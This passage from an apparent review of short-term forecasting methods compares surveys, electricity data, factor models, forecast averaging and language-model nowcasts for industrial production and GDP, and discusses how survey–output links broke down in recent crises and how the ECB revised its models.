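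Surveys mattered more early in the quarter, before any production figures for it were available. In the first month, removing them raised the RMSFE from 0.28 to 0.30, while removing the real-activity data left it unchanged. Bańbura and Rünstler also tried three versions of the model with other numbers of factors and shocks. In these, removing the surveys in the first month raised the RMSFE from 0.27–0.29 to 0.34–0.36, and removing the real-activity data raised it by at most 0.01.

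The removal test is also biased, because Bańbura and Rünstler treated the removed series as missing but kept the coefficients they had estimated with all 76. A forecaster who built a model without surveys from the start could choose other factors and might lose less accuracy. The test covers only 32 quarters and uses revised data, which probably makes the real-activity series look more useful than they were in real time.

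For industrial production, the most important detail is that all 32 of the panel's real-activity series came out at least a month late and none measured electricity use. In Bavaria, a precise hard series was available as early as the survey and forecast better.

### Selected indicators or factors

The other main choice is between a few carefully selected indicators and factors drawn from many. Bulligan and colleagues compared twelve models for Italian production at horizons of one to three months. The factor models also beat ARIMA significantly, but the selected-indicator models improved on them by up to 30–40% at short horizons.

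That figure is the best case, but even half of it would be large compared with the 5–8% that surveys gained over an autoregression in Bavaria. The selected-indicator models also encompassed the factor models, so adding the factor models' forecasts to theirs would not have improved accuracy.

Bulligan and colleagues ran their tests with both the figures available at the time and the latest revised ones, and concluded that researchers had worried too much about data revisions and the method of estimation. This is some reassurance about studies that had only revised data, such as the Bavarian one. However, their conclusion applies to Italian production in their sample, and a year with unusually large revisions could still change a ranking.

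The factor models probably did worse in part because a good hard indicator, such as electricity use, gets only a tiny weight in a factor drawn from 110 mixed series.

Two other Italian studies support using factors to summarise business surveys, whose series move together. Costantini found that survey factors beat an autoregression, and Girardi and colleagues found that adding a survey factor to a bridge equation improved it. The results of Bulligan and colleagues do not contradict the second study's design, which keeps the hard indicators separate and selects them one by one.

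*Forecasting Industrial Production in the Euro Area*, by Bodo, Golinelli and Parigi, compares models ranging from ARIMA to systems of several equations. The best forecasts came from a model with only two explanatory series, US industrial production and the European Commission's business confidence index for manufacturing.

Brunhes-Lesage and Darné reached a less clear-cut result for France. They forecast the current month's industrial production with regressions on past production and on current and past indicators, and with dynamic factor models. Using both kinds of model helped them choose economically sensible indicators from a large dataset. In a rolling-window replay, the model confidence set kept several of these models as equally accurate.

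*Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity at the ECB* (Bańbura and Saiz, 2020) describes how the European Central Bank reviewed its GDP models in 2015. The bank had been using bridge equations and large factor models. Both made large errors in the financial crisis and then overestimated the recovery, and the factor models did worse on both counts. The bank switched to two small bridge equations, one linking GDP to industrial production and value added in services, and the other linking it to purchasing managers' indices.

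After the switch, the bank kept factor models in a smaller role. They use about 30 series and are among the auxiliary models that fill in the missing months of the indicators. In the bank's tests, the fine sectoral detail of panels with 100 series or more did not make forecasts more accurate.

### Why averages of forecasts do well

If several models are about equally accurate, a forecaster can average them instead of choosing one. Each model's error has a part that the others share, such as a strike that no indicator recorded, and a part of its own. Averaging leaves the shared part intact and shrinks the rest. With N equally accurate models whose errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, the average has a relative RMSFE of

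√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

compared with any single model. The table shows how quickly the gain runs out.

| Number of models | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Combining two models that use different information reduces the forecast error more than combining ten variants of the same equation. If the models are equally accurate, averaging two whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces the error by 13%, while averaging ten whose errors have a correlation of 0.95 reduces it by 2%. Combining an electricity equation with a survey equation is therefore better than combining two survey equations with slightly different lags.

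Including a weak model can make an average forecast less accurate. With two models whose forecast errors have a correlation of 0.8, a simple average beats the better model only if the other model's RMSFE is at most 11% higher. The limit is 30% at a correlation of 0.5 and 5% at 0.9. Forecasters should therefore remove clearly inferior models before averaging, for example with a model confidence set.

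Simple averages of forecasts often beat combinations that give the more accurate model a larger weight, although in theory the larger weight could do better. Forecasters call this the average puzzle, and Bulligan and colleagues saw their own results in that light. Much of the puzzle comes from error in estimating the weights. If two models' forecast errors have a correlation of 0.8 and one model is 5% less accurate, the ideal weights are 62% on the better model and 38% on the other. These weights give an RMSFE 3.1% below the better model's, compared with 2.8% for equal weights. If the forecaster estimates the weights from 24 past months, the noise in them reduces the expected gain to about 1%. Even with 96 past months, estimated weights are only about as good as equal ones.

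Picking the model with the best recent record brings no gain at all if the models are really equally good.

The ECB takes a simple average of ten models, which combine two bridge equations with indicator forecasts from five auxiliary models. Bańbura and Saiz tested the models on the data available at each date since 2005, measuring accuracy over two years at a time. The best model kept changing, but the average typically did about as well as whichever was best at the time. The average was more accurate than ECB staff forecasts during the financial crisis and less accurate from 2015 to 2019.

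Averaging forecasts cannot remove an error that all the models share. After the financial crisis, the ECB's bridge equations and factor models both overestimated growth, so an average of their forecasts would also have been too high.

### Language models against professional forecasters

Forecasts by professional economists can be combined in the same way, and the Bloomberg consensus for US statistics is the median of their predictions. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, compared it with hourly nowcasts from four language models that could search the web: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two sizes of Qwen3. The test covered 16 US indicators, including monthly growth in industrial production, from November 2025 to March 2026. The models made every nowcast before the official release, so they could not have memorised the answer. For industrial production,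 they scored slightly better than the consensus on average, but the score measures how well a forecast explains share prices around the release, which industrial production hardly moves. Their errors in predicting the figure itself for February and March were large at first and fell sharply as the release approached, until Claude and Qwen3 roughly matched the consensus. None of the models predicted the turn in March, when production fell by 0.5%. They predicted rises of 0.15–0.30%, and the consensus was a rise of 0.1%. Five months of data are too few to show which of these forecasters is better when their results are so close. The comparison also had no bridge equation for industrial production, and all four models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about newer ones.

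### Why the studies disagree

*‘Lean’ versus ‘Rich’ Data Sets* (Lombardi and Maier, 2010) tests a dynamic factor model of GDP against an equation containing only past GDP and the purchasing managers' index. The table compares the main studies, and its ratios are relative RMSFEs.

| Study | Country | Target | Sample | Horizon | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehmann and Möhrle | Bavaria | Production | 96 months, 2012–2019 | Current month | Autoregression, two steps ahead | Electricity 0.85, surveys 0.92–0.95 |
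| Galdi and colleagues | Italy | Production | 86 calm months, 2014–2021 | Current month | Autoregression with the previous month's figure | Electricity 1.27, surveys 1.03–1.05 |
| Bulligan and colleagues | Italy | Production | Real-time and revised data | 1–3 months | ARIMA, factor models | Selected indicators up to 30–40% better than factors |
| Brunhes-Lesage and Darné | France | Production | Rolling window | Current month | Each other | Several models equally accurate |
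| Zhao and colleagues | United States | Production | 5 months, 2025–2026 | Last nowcast before release | Median of professional forecasters | Language models about equal |
| Bańbura and Rünstler | Euro area | GDP | 32 quarters, 1998–2005 | Last month of the quarter | Autoregression | 0.81 with all data, 0.87 without surveys |
| Lombardi and Maier | Euro area | GDP | 2000–2007 and 2008–2009 | Previous, current and next quarter | Purchasing managers' index | Factor model better in calm years, less so in the recession |
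| Bańbura and Saiz | Euro area | GDP | Since 2005 | Six weeks before the quarter's end | Best of ten models | Average about as accurate |

The widest gap is between the two electricity results, 0.85 for Bavaria and 1.27 for Italy. Much of it comes from the unfair advantage of the Italian benchmark, which already had the previous month's production. If growth reverses 30% of the previous month's change, an autoregression that also has to predict the missing month has an error about 22% larger when forecasting the index level. Under that assumption, making the Italian benchmark predict the missing month too would lower the electricity ratio from 1.27 to about 1.04.

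The electricity data differ too. The Italian equations used total consumption and had to remove the effects of weather and holidays, whereas the Bavarian series covered mainly manufacturers. When Lehmann and Möhrle used total consumption for Germany, the ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.95, no better than the ratio for a survey. Part of that loss of accuracy comes from switching from Bavaria to Germany, so the test cannot show how much comes from including households and small firms. A forecaster with only grid totals should still expect smaller gains from electricity data than the Bavarian study found.

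The choice of panel explains much of the disagreement about factors. Factors forecast well when researchers drew them from a business survey, and less well when they came from a large mixture of series. Adding more data of the same kind did not reliably help either. When Lombardi and Maier added monthly indicators from individual countries to their euro-area factor model, its accuracy became more uneven, especially for the components of GDP in the recession.

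In their study, the ranking also depended on the years tested. The factor model was clearly more accurate than the equation with the purchasing managers' index in 2000–2007. It was much less able to beat that equation in 2008–2009, because purchasing managers changed their answers almost at once while the factor model adjusted slowly. The model's first factor was very highly correlated with the index, so the two methods tracked much the same thing at different speeds.

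Forecast accuracy varies a great deal even between ordinary years. Between 2012 and 2019, the Bavarian electricity equation had an RMSFE of 0.9 percentage points in its best years and 2.4 in its worst. The gap in RMSFE between electricity and the best survey over the same period was about 0.13 points.

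## When surveys and output stop moving together

A bridge equation assumes that a given survey balance will correspond to about the same output growth in the forecast period as in the estimation sample. In August 2026 the euro-area manufacturing PMI rose to 52.8, indicating the fastest growth in four years according to Trading Economics' *Eurozone Manufacturing Growth Picks Up Slightly* (2026), but official industrial production fell by 0.5% that month. Surveys and output also diverged in 2008–09, 2020 and 2021–23, for different reasons.

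### A balance has no scale for a slump

INSEE's business climate indicator for France fell by 22 points between the third quarter of 2008 and the first quarter of 2009, and GDP fell by 3.2%. Between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, the indicator fell by 42 points and GDP by 17.7%. Applying the ratio from the earlier recession would have predicted a fall in GDP of 6.1%. Bourassi, Claisse and Phung (2024), in *Nowcasting French GDP Growth During Exceptional Periods*, compared three surveys this way for the French Treasury. The PMI fell 2.6 times as much in 2020 as in 2008–09 and the Banque de France indicator only 1.2 times as much, while GDP fell more than five times as much.

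The surveys record only the direction of a change, so if 90% of firms report lower output, the forecaster cannot tell whether their output fell by 3% or 30%.

Converting the answers to a growth rate does not solve this. If 90% of firms answer "down", 5% "same" and 5% "up", and the "no change" band is plus or minus 1%, the Carlson-Parkin formula gives a fall of 8%. If 3% of firms then switch from "same" to "up", the estimated fall nearly triples, to 22%.

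### A shifting idea of normal

Bańbura and Saiz give several reasons why the ECB's models overestimated the recovery after the financial crisis, including poor coverage of services and the shrinking share of industry in the economy. Surveys and hard data had also behaved differently in the crisis, which made it difficult to estimate how they were related.

Firms may also have changed their standards. Bourassi and colleagues report that managers seem to have adjusted to a lower "new normal" after the crises of 2008–09 and 2011–13. If a balance of −5 used to accompany growth of 0.2% a month, and firms now give the same answers when output is flat, an equation estimated on the old data will overpredict growth by 0.2 percentage points every month.

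In 2020, by contrast, the PMI understated the recovery in output. French manufacturing value added fell by nearly 20% in the second quarter and rose by 22% in the third. But a version of the PMI corrected for delivery times stayed below 50, the no-change level, until March 2021. Managers were apparently comparing their output with its level before the pandemic, although they were asked to compare it with the previous month.

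### Shortages that look like strong demand

When a car factory runs out of semiconductors, it produces less while its customers keep ordering, so its order book grows. The manager may rate the order book "more than sufficient" even though output has fallen. Suppliers' delivery times also lengthen. With the PMI's fixed weights, a 10-point rise in the delivery-times index adds 1.5 points to the headline, while a 4-point fall in the output index subtracts 1.0, so the headline rises by half a point although output is weaker.

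Stocks of finished goods usually rise when demand is weaker than expected, but in 2021–22 some firms were building them up as a precaution against shortages, so rising stocks were a less reliable sign of weak demand.

Bourassi and colleagues measured the effect on nowcasts of French GDP. The conventional models use a composite survey indicator, while the alternatives each use three indicators that an automatic procedure selected from a large dataset. The table gives the RMSFE in percentage points of quarterly growth.

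| Data available at | Conventional, 2016–2019 | Conventional, 2021–2023 | Alternative, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of month 1 | 0.174 | 0.341 | 0.128 |
| End of month 2 | 0.146 | 0.347 | 0.175 |
| End of month 3 | 0.142 | 0.311 | 0.123 |
| Just before the GDP release | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.072 |

The error of the conventional models roughly doubled, partly because GDP itself was more volatile. The alternative models look much better, but the Treasury economists chose them from about 28,000 combinations for their accuracy in the same nine quarters. By a rough calculation, if they had compared just 1,000 models that all had a true RMSFE of 0.34 and a pairwise error correlation of 0.8, the best would still have shown an RMSFE of about 0.2 over nine quarters.

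Some of the selected indicators make economic sense. Stocks of finished goods appeared in all 100 of the best models for the last forecast before the GDP release, and staff shortages appeared in 52. The gold price appeared in 19, which is harder to explain. When Bourassi and colleagues selected the models in real time, using only past accuracy, the RMSFE at the end of the first month was 0.51, far worse than the conventional models' 0.34. The alternative models also did worse than the conventional ones in 2016–2019.

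Shortages returned in 2026 with the war in the Middle East. In May, delivery delays were the worst since June 2022 and pushed the euro-area PMI up, while new orders stagnated and production growth slowed, according to Trading Economics.

### Irish output and the euro area since 2025

In early 2025, American customers bought European goods ahead of higher US tariffs. Battistini and Gareis (2025), in *Manufacturing versus services*, show that euro-area pharmaceutical output rose by nearly 9% in March and fell by a similar amount in the second quarter. Manufacturers reported a marked improvement in activity, though it was still below its long-term average.

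Surveys and output diverged in August 2025, when euro-area production fell by 1.2% although manufacturers had become more optimistic (ING, *Eurozone industrial production slumps in August despite previous optimism*, 2025). Irish output rose by 9.8% that month, so production in the rest of the euro area fell by more than 1.2%. The PMI then slid from 50.7 in August to 48.8 in December, while output grew in most of the large economies (Colijn, *Eurozone industrial production on the rise*, 2026). In January 2026 production fell by 1.5% on the first estimate, despite an improving PMI. Société Générale economists quoted in FXStreet's *Euro area* (2026) blamed pharmaceuticals and energy-intensive industries.

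The table shows the months since April with both a PMI and a production figure available. The production figures come from Eurostat's November release, and the September PMI comes from EconoTimes' *Eurozone Manufacturing Expands for Ninth Month as Input Costs Hit Five-Month High* (2026).

| 2026 | Manufacturing PMI | Euro-area production (% change) | Irish production (% change) |
|---|---|---|---|
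| April | 52.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| May | 51.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| July | 51.9 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| August | 52.8 | −0.5 | −5.5 |
| September | 52.9 | 0.2 | −5.5 |

By September the PMI had been above 50 for months, but production was still 0.6% lower than in April and 1.5% lower than a year earlier. Economists had expected an annual fall of only 0.2%, according to trend.at's *Industrieproduktion im Euroraum steigt leicht* (2026). In November the PMI rose further, to 53.0.

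Most of the gap seems to come from Ireland, where output fell by 10.2% between April and September. The Irish Times' *Industrial production slumps after 2025 tariff rush* (2026) links this year's slump to the pharmaceutical boom of 2025. Ireland would explain the whole fall in euro-area output since April if it accounted for 6% of that output in April, and the whole annual fall if its share was 8% a year earlier. In the year to September, output fell by 7.5% in non-durable consumer goods, which include medicines, and rose slightly in intermediate goods, capital goods, durable consumer goods and energy.

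A survey hardly registers a large swing in one plant's output, because it records only the direction of the change. A pharmaceutical plant that halves its output answers "down", and so does a plant of the same size that cuts output by 3%. In the official index, the first cut counts about 17 times as much as the second.

The survey tracked output better at the country level. From April to September, output rose by 1.7% in Germany and fell by 1.7% in France. In November, according to ActionForex, the PMI showed expansion accelerating in Germany and contraction deepening in France. A forecaster of the euro-area total could therefore use surveys for most countries and allow a much wider margin of error for Ireland.

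Some gaps also disappear when Eurostat revises its figures. Eurostat's *Industrial production down by 0.2% in the euro area* (2026) reported that Irish output fell 5.2% in May. By November Eurostat had revised that fall to 0.6%. It had also revised the euro-area figure from −0.2% to +0.2%, which fits the PMI of 51.6 much better. Eurostat may still revise the Irish falls of August and September.

### Noticing a break

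The simplest warning is a run of errors with the same sign. If positive and negative errors are equally likely and independent, the chance that six given consecutive errors have the same sign is 1 in 32. But over 96 months, a forecaster has about a three in four chance of seeing such a run even if nothing has changed. A run of ten is better evidence, since it would occur by chance in only about 8% of such periods. Errors in nowcasts made two steps ahead overlap, which makes long runs more common.

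The average error is harder to interpret. Suppose the usual error has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the link between surveys and output shifts so that the equation predicts 1 point too much every month, the average error becomes statistically significant after about nine months. If it predicts only 0.2 points too much, the average error takes 18 years to become significant.

Another method is to re-estimate the survey coefficient over a rolling window and plot it. With 60 months and a standardised factor, its standard error is about 0.19, so a drop from 0.4 to 0.1 between two non-overlapping windows is barely more than one standard error of the difference. The plotted line will look smoother than this sampling error would suggest, because neighbouring windows share almost all their months.

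Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi developed a formal version, the fluctuation test, which computes a statistic like Diebold and Mariano's over a moving window and has its own critical values. Galdi and colleagues used it with windows of about ten months to compare their switching electricity model with survey equations for Italy. The models did about equally well in calm years, and the electricity model was significantly better throughout 2020. But with windows this short, the test can detect only very large changes.

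Disagreement between survey questions often appears before a gap between surveys and output, because detecting it does not require the official figures. Strong demand raises output and lengthens delivery times, while a shortage lengthens delivery times and lowers output. The ECB uses this difference in output to separate demand shocks from supply shocks. If the headline PMI rises while its output index falls, the forecaster should suspect a shortage and use the output index instead of the headline.

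### Shorter windows and corrected intercepts

Once the link between surveys and output has shifted, data from before the shift bias the forecasts. A forecaster can drop those data by using a shorter estimation window, or keep them and apply an intercept correction, which adds the average of the latest errors to each new forecast. Both methods rely more heavily on a few recent observations, so they make the forecasts noisier.

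The table shows how large a shift must be before each remedy lowers the expected squared error. The calculations assume an equation with three coefficients, a long window of 120 months, and independent monthly errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Remedy | Increase in squared error from noise | Smallest shift worth correcting (points a month) |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 60 months | 2.5% | 0.24 |
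| Window of 36 months | 5.8% | 0.36 |
| Average of the last 24 errors | 4.2% | 0.31 |
| Average of the last 12 errors | 8.3% | 0.43 |
| Average of the last 6 errors | 16.7% | 0.61 |

None of them would help with a shift of 0.2 points. Such a shift is less serious for a nowcast than it sounds, because each new official figure resets the level and the bias builds up over only two months.

The remedies also differ in how soon they work. A 36-month window contains data from before the break for three years, whereas the average of the last six errors reflects only the new relationship after six months, plus the publication delay. But that average also picks up one-off events. If plants close for longer than usual in August and output falls by 3 points more than predicted, the correction will lower each of the next six forecasts by half a point, just when output is recovering.

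### Down-weighting extreme months

One extreme month can distort an equation for years. Suppose that in 59 ordinary months a survey factor has a standard deviation of 1 and output rises by 0.4% for each unit of the factor. In the 60th month the factor is −4 and output falls by 20%. Least squares without a constant, estimated on all 60 months, gives a coefficient of 1.38, more than three times the original, so the equation will predict changes in output that are too large when the survey moves only slightly.

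Weighted least squares divides each month's squared error by its expected variance. If the forecaster assumes errors in the extreme month are ten times as large as usual, that month gets a hundredth of the normal weight and the coefficient is 0.41.

Bourassi and colleagues left out the worst crisis quarters and estimated their alternative models by robust regression. This method starts with an ordinary regression, reduces the weight of the observations with the largest errors, and repeats until the coefficients settle. Stochastic volatility models instead let the variance of the errors change over time and estimate it along with everything else.

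All these methods discard information about crises. In the example, the reweighted equation would predict a fall of 1.6% the next time the factor reaches −4. If the larger response was genuine, the forecast error would be about as large as before.

### Separate equations for calm and crisis

Galdi and colleagues used electricity in a regime-switching model, which keeps the extreme months in the sample but estimates separate coefficients for them. In Italy, electricity mattered only in the volatile regime, where its coefficient was 5.24 (standard error 0.51). The same method did not fix the survey-based models. The table gives the RMSFE for Italian production from March to December 2020, in index points.

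| Predictor | Linear equation | Switching equation |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 14.90 | 12.13 |
| Oil price | 15.19 | 15.11 |
| Production expectations | 15.98 | 21.81 |
| Business confidence | 17.33 | 26.03 |
| Past production only | 17.94 | 18.69 |

Regime switching raised the error of the business confidence equation by half. One likely reason is that the volatile regime contained only a few months of 2008–09 before the pandemic, so its coefficients reflected little more than the financial crisis, which was a different kind of shock from the lockdown.

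Even the electricity result is fragile. The best model assumes that a degree of heating and a degree of cooling affect demand equally. When Galdi and colleagues estimated the two effects separately, the error over the same ten months rose from 12.13 to 18.91, higher than the autoregression's. Replacing the best model's seasonal terms with a sine curve raised the error to 38.85. Each regime in the best model has eight coefficients and its own error variance, and a version with three regimes had serious convergence problems.

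In *Regime-Dependent Nowcasting of the Austrian Economy*, Hlouskova and Fortin (2026) defined bad times by observable thresholds, such as an economic sentiment indicator below 100, inflation above 2% or unusually volatile share prices, instead of estimating the regimes. They compared averages of the best regime-dependent models with averages of the best ordinary ones over the 20 quarters from 2015 to 2019. The table shows the RMSFE for GDP growth in percentage points.

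| Forecast made | With regimes | Without regimes |
|---|---|---|
| In the previous quarter | 0.462 | 0.448 |
| With data for month 1 | 0.403 | 0.404 |
| With data for months 1–2 | 0.410 | 0.459 |
| With data for months 1–3 | 0.397 | 0.455 |

Hlouskova and Fortin call this strong evidence for regimes, but the gain of 11–13% appears only in the last two rows. If the errors of the two averages have a correlation of 0.8, the Diebold-Mariano statistic for the third row is about 0.8, which is far from significant. The average with regimes also combines 50 models, compared with 20 in the other, so part of the gain may come from combining more models.

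Hlouskova and Fortin found that, with data for two months of the quarter, models containing industrial production received 28% of the combined weight in bad times and 4% in good times. Models containing firms' production expectations received 3% in bad times and 44% in good times. This fits the other evidence that surveys stop tracking output mainly in crises. However, they left the pandemic out of their main test, and when they included 2020 and 2021, all the models forecast extremely badly.

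A model can also let the effect of the survey vary smoothly instead of switching. Bruno (2009), in *Non-linear relation between industrial production and business surveys data*, used a non-parametric model, which estimates the curve linking the survey to output without assuming its shape. It forecast industrial production clearly better than a linear model. Bruno suggests that non-linear models often disappoint because researchers choose the wrong formula for the curve. A non-parametric model avoids that choice, but its curve at any point depends mainly on months with similar survey values. If only four months in the sample had a balance below −30, the forecast for a deep recession depends mainly on those four.

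### The ECB's revised models

The ECB has combined several of these remedies. Eraslan, Fabbri and Saiz (2025), in *Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity in an uncertain world*, explain that the link between surveys and activity has become weaker and less stable. The ECB therefore removed purchasing managers' indices from its bridge equations for GDP, which now use only value added in industry, construction and services. Surveys still help to forecast those three series, alongside more hard data than before. The auxiliary models for these forecasts allow for stochastic volatility and outliers. The point forecast is now the median of the possible outcomes, which is less sensitive to extreme values than the mean.

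Eraslan and colleagues tested the old and new models on the data available at each date from the first quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025. The old models tended to predict too little growth. The new models had a bias closer to zero and smaller errors, but the ECB staff projections, which include judgement, were more accurate overall. Before the pandemic, the old models had been better than the new ones. The test covers only 14 quarters, and the errors did not fall steadily as more data came in, which suggests that chance plays a large part.

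The ECB is also experimenting with a quantile regression forest, which averages 1,000 decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits past quarters into groups according to the values of the indicators, so it can represent non-linear effects without a formula. Towards the end of the quarter, the forest was more accurate than the new bridge models, especially in 2022, but it was slightly less accurate over a longer test starting in 2017.

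Between May and July 2025, weak surveys lowered the new system's nowcast for the third quarter while production figures raised it. Worse-than-expected production figures lowered it in mid-August and mid-October, and revisions to past production data raised it in September. The nowcast stayed between 0.2% and 0.3% for most of that time and ended just below 0.2%, close to the first official estimate.
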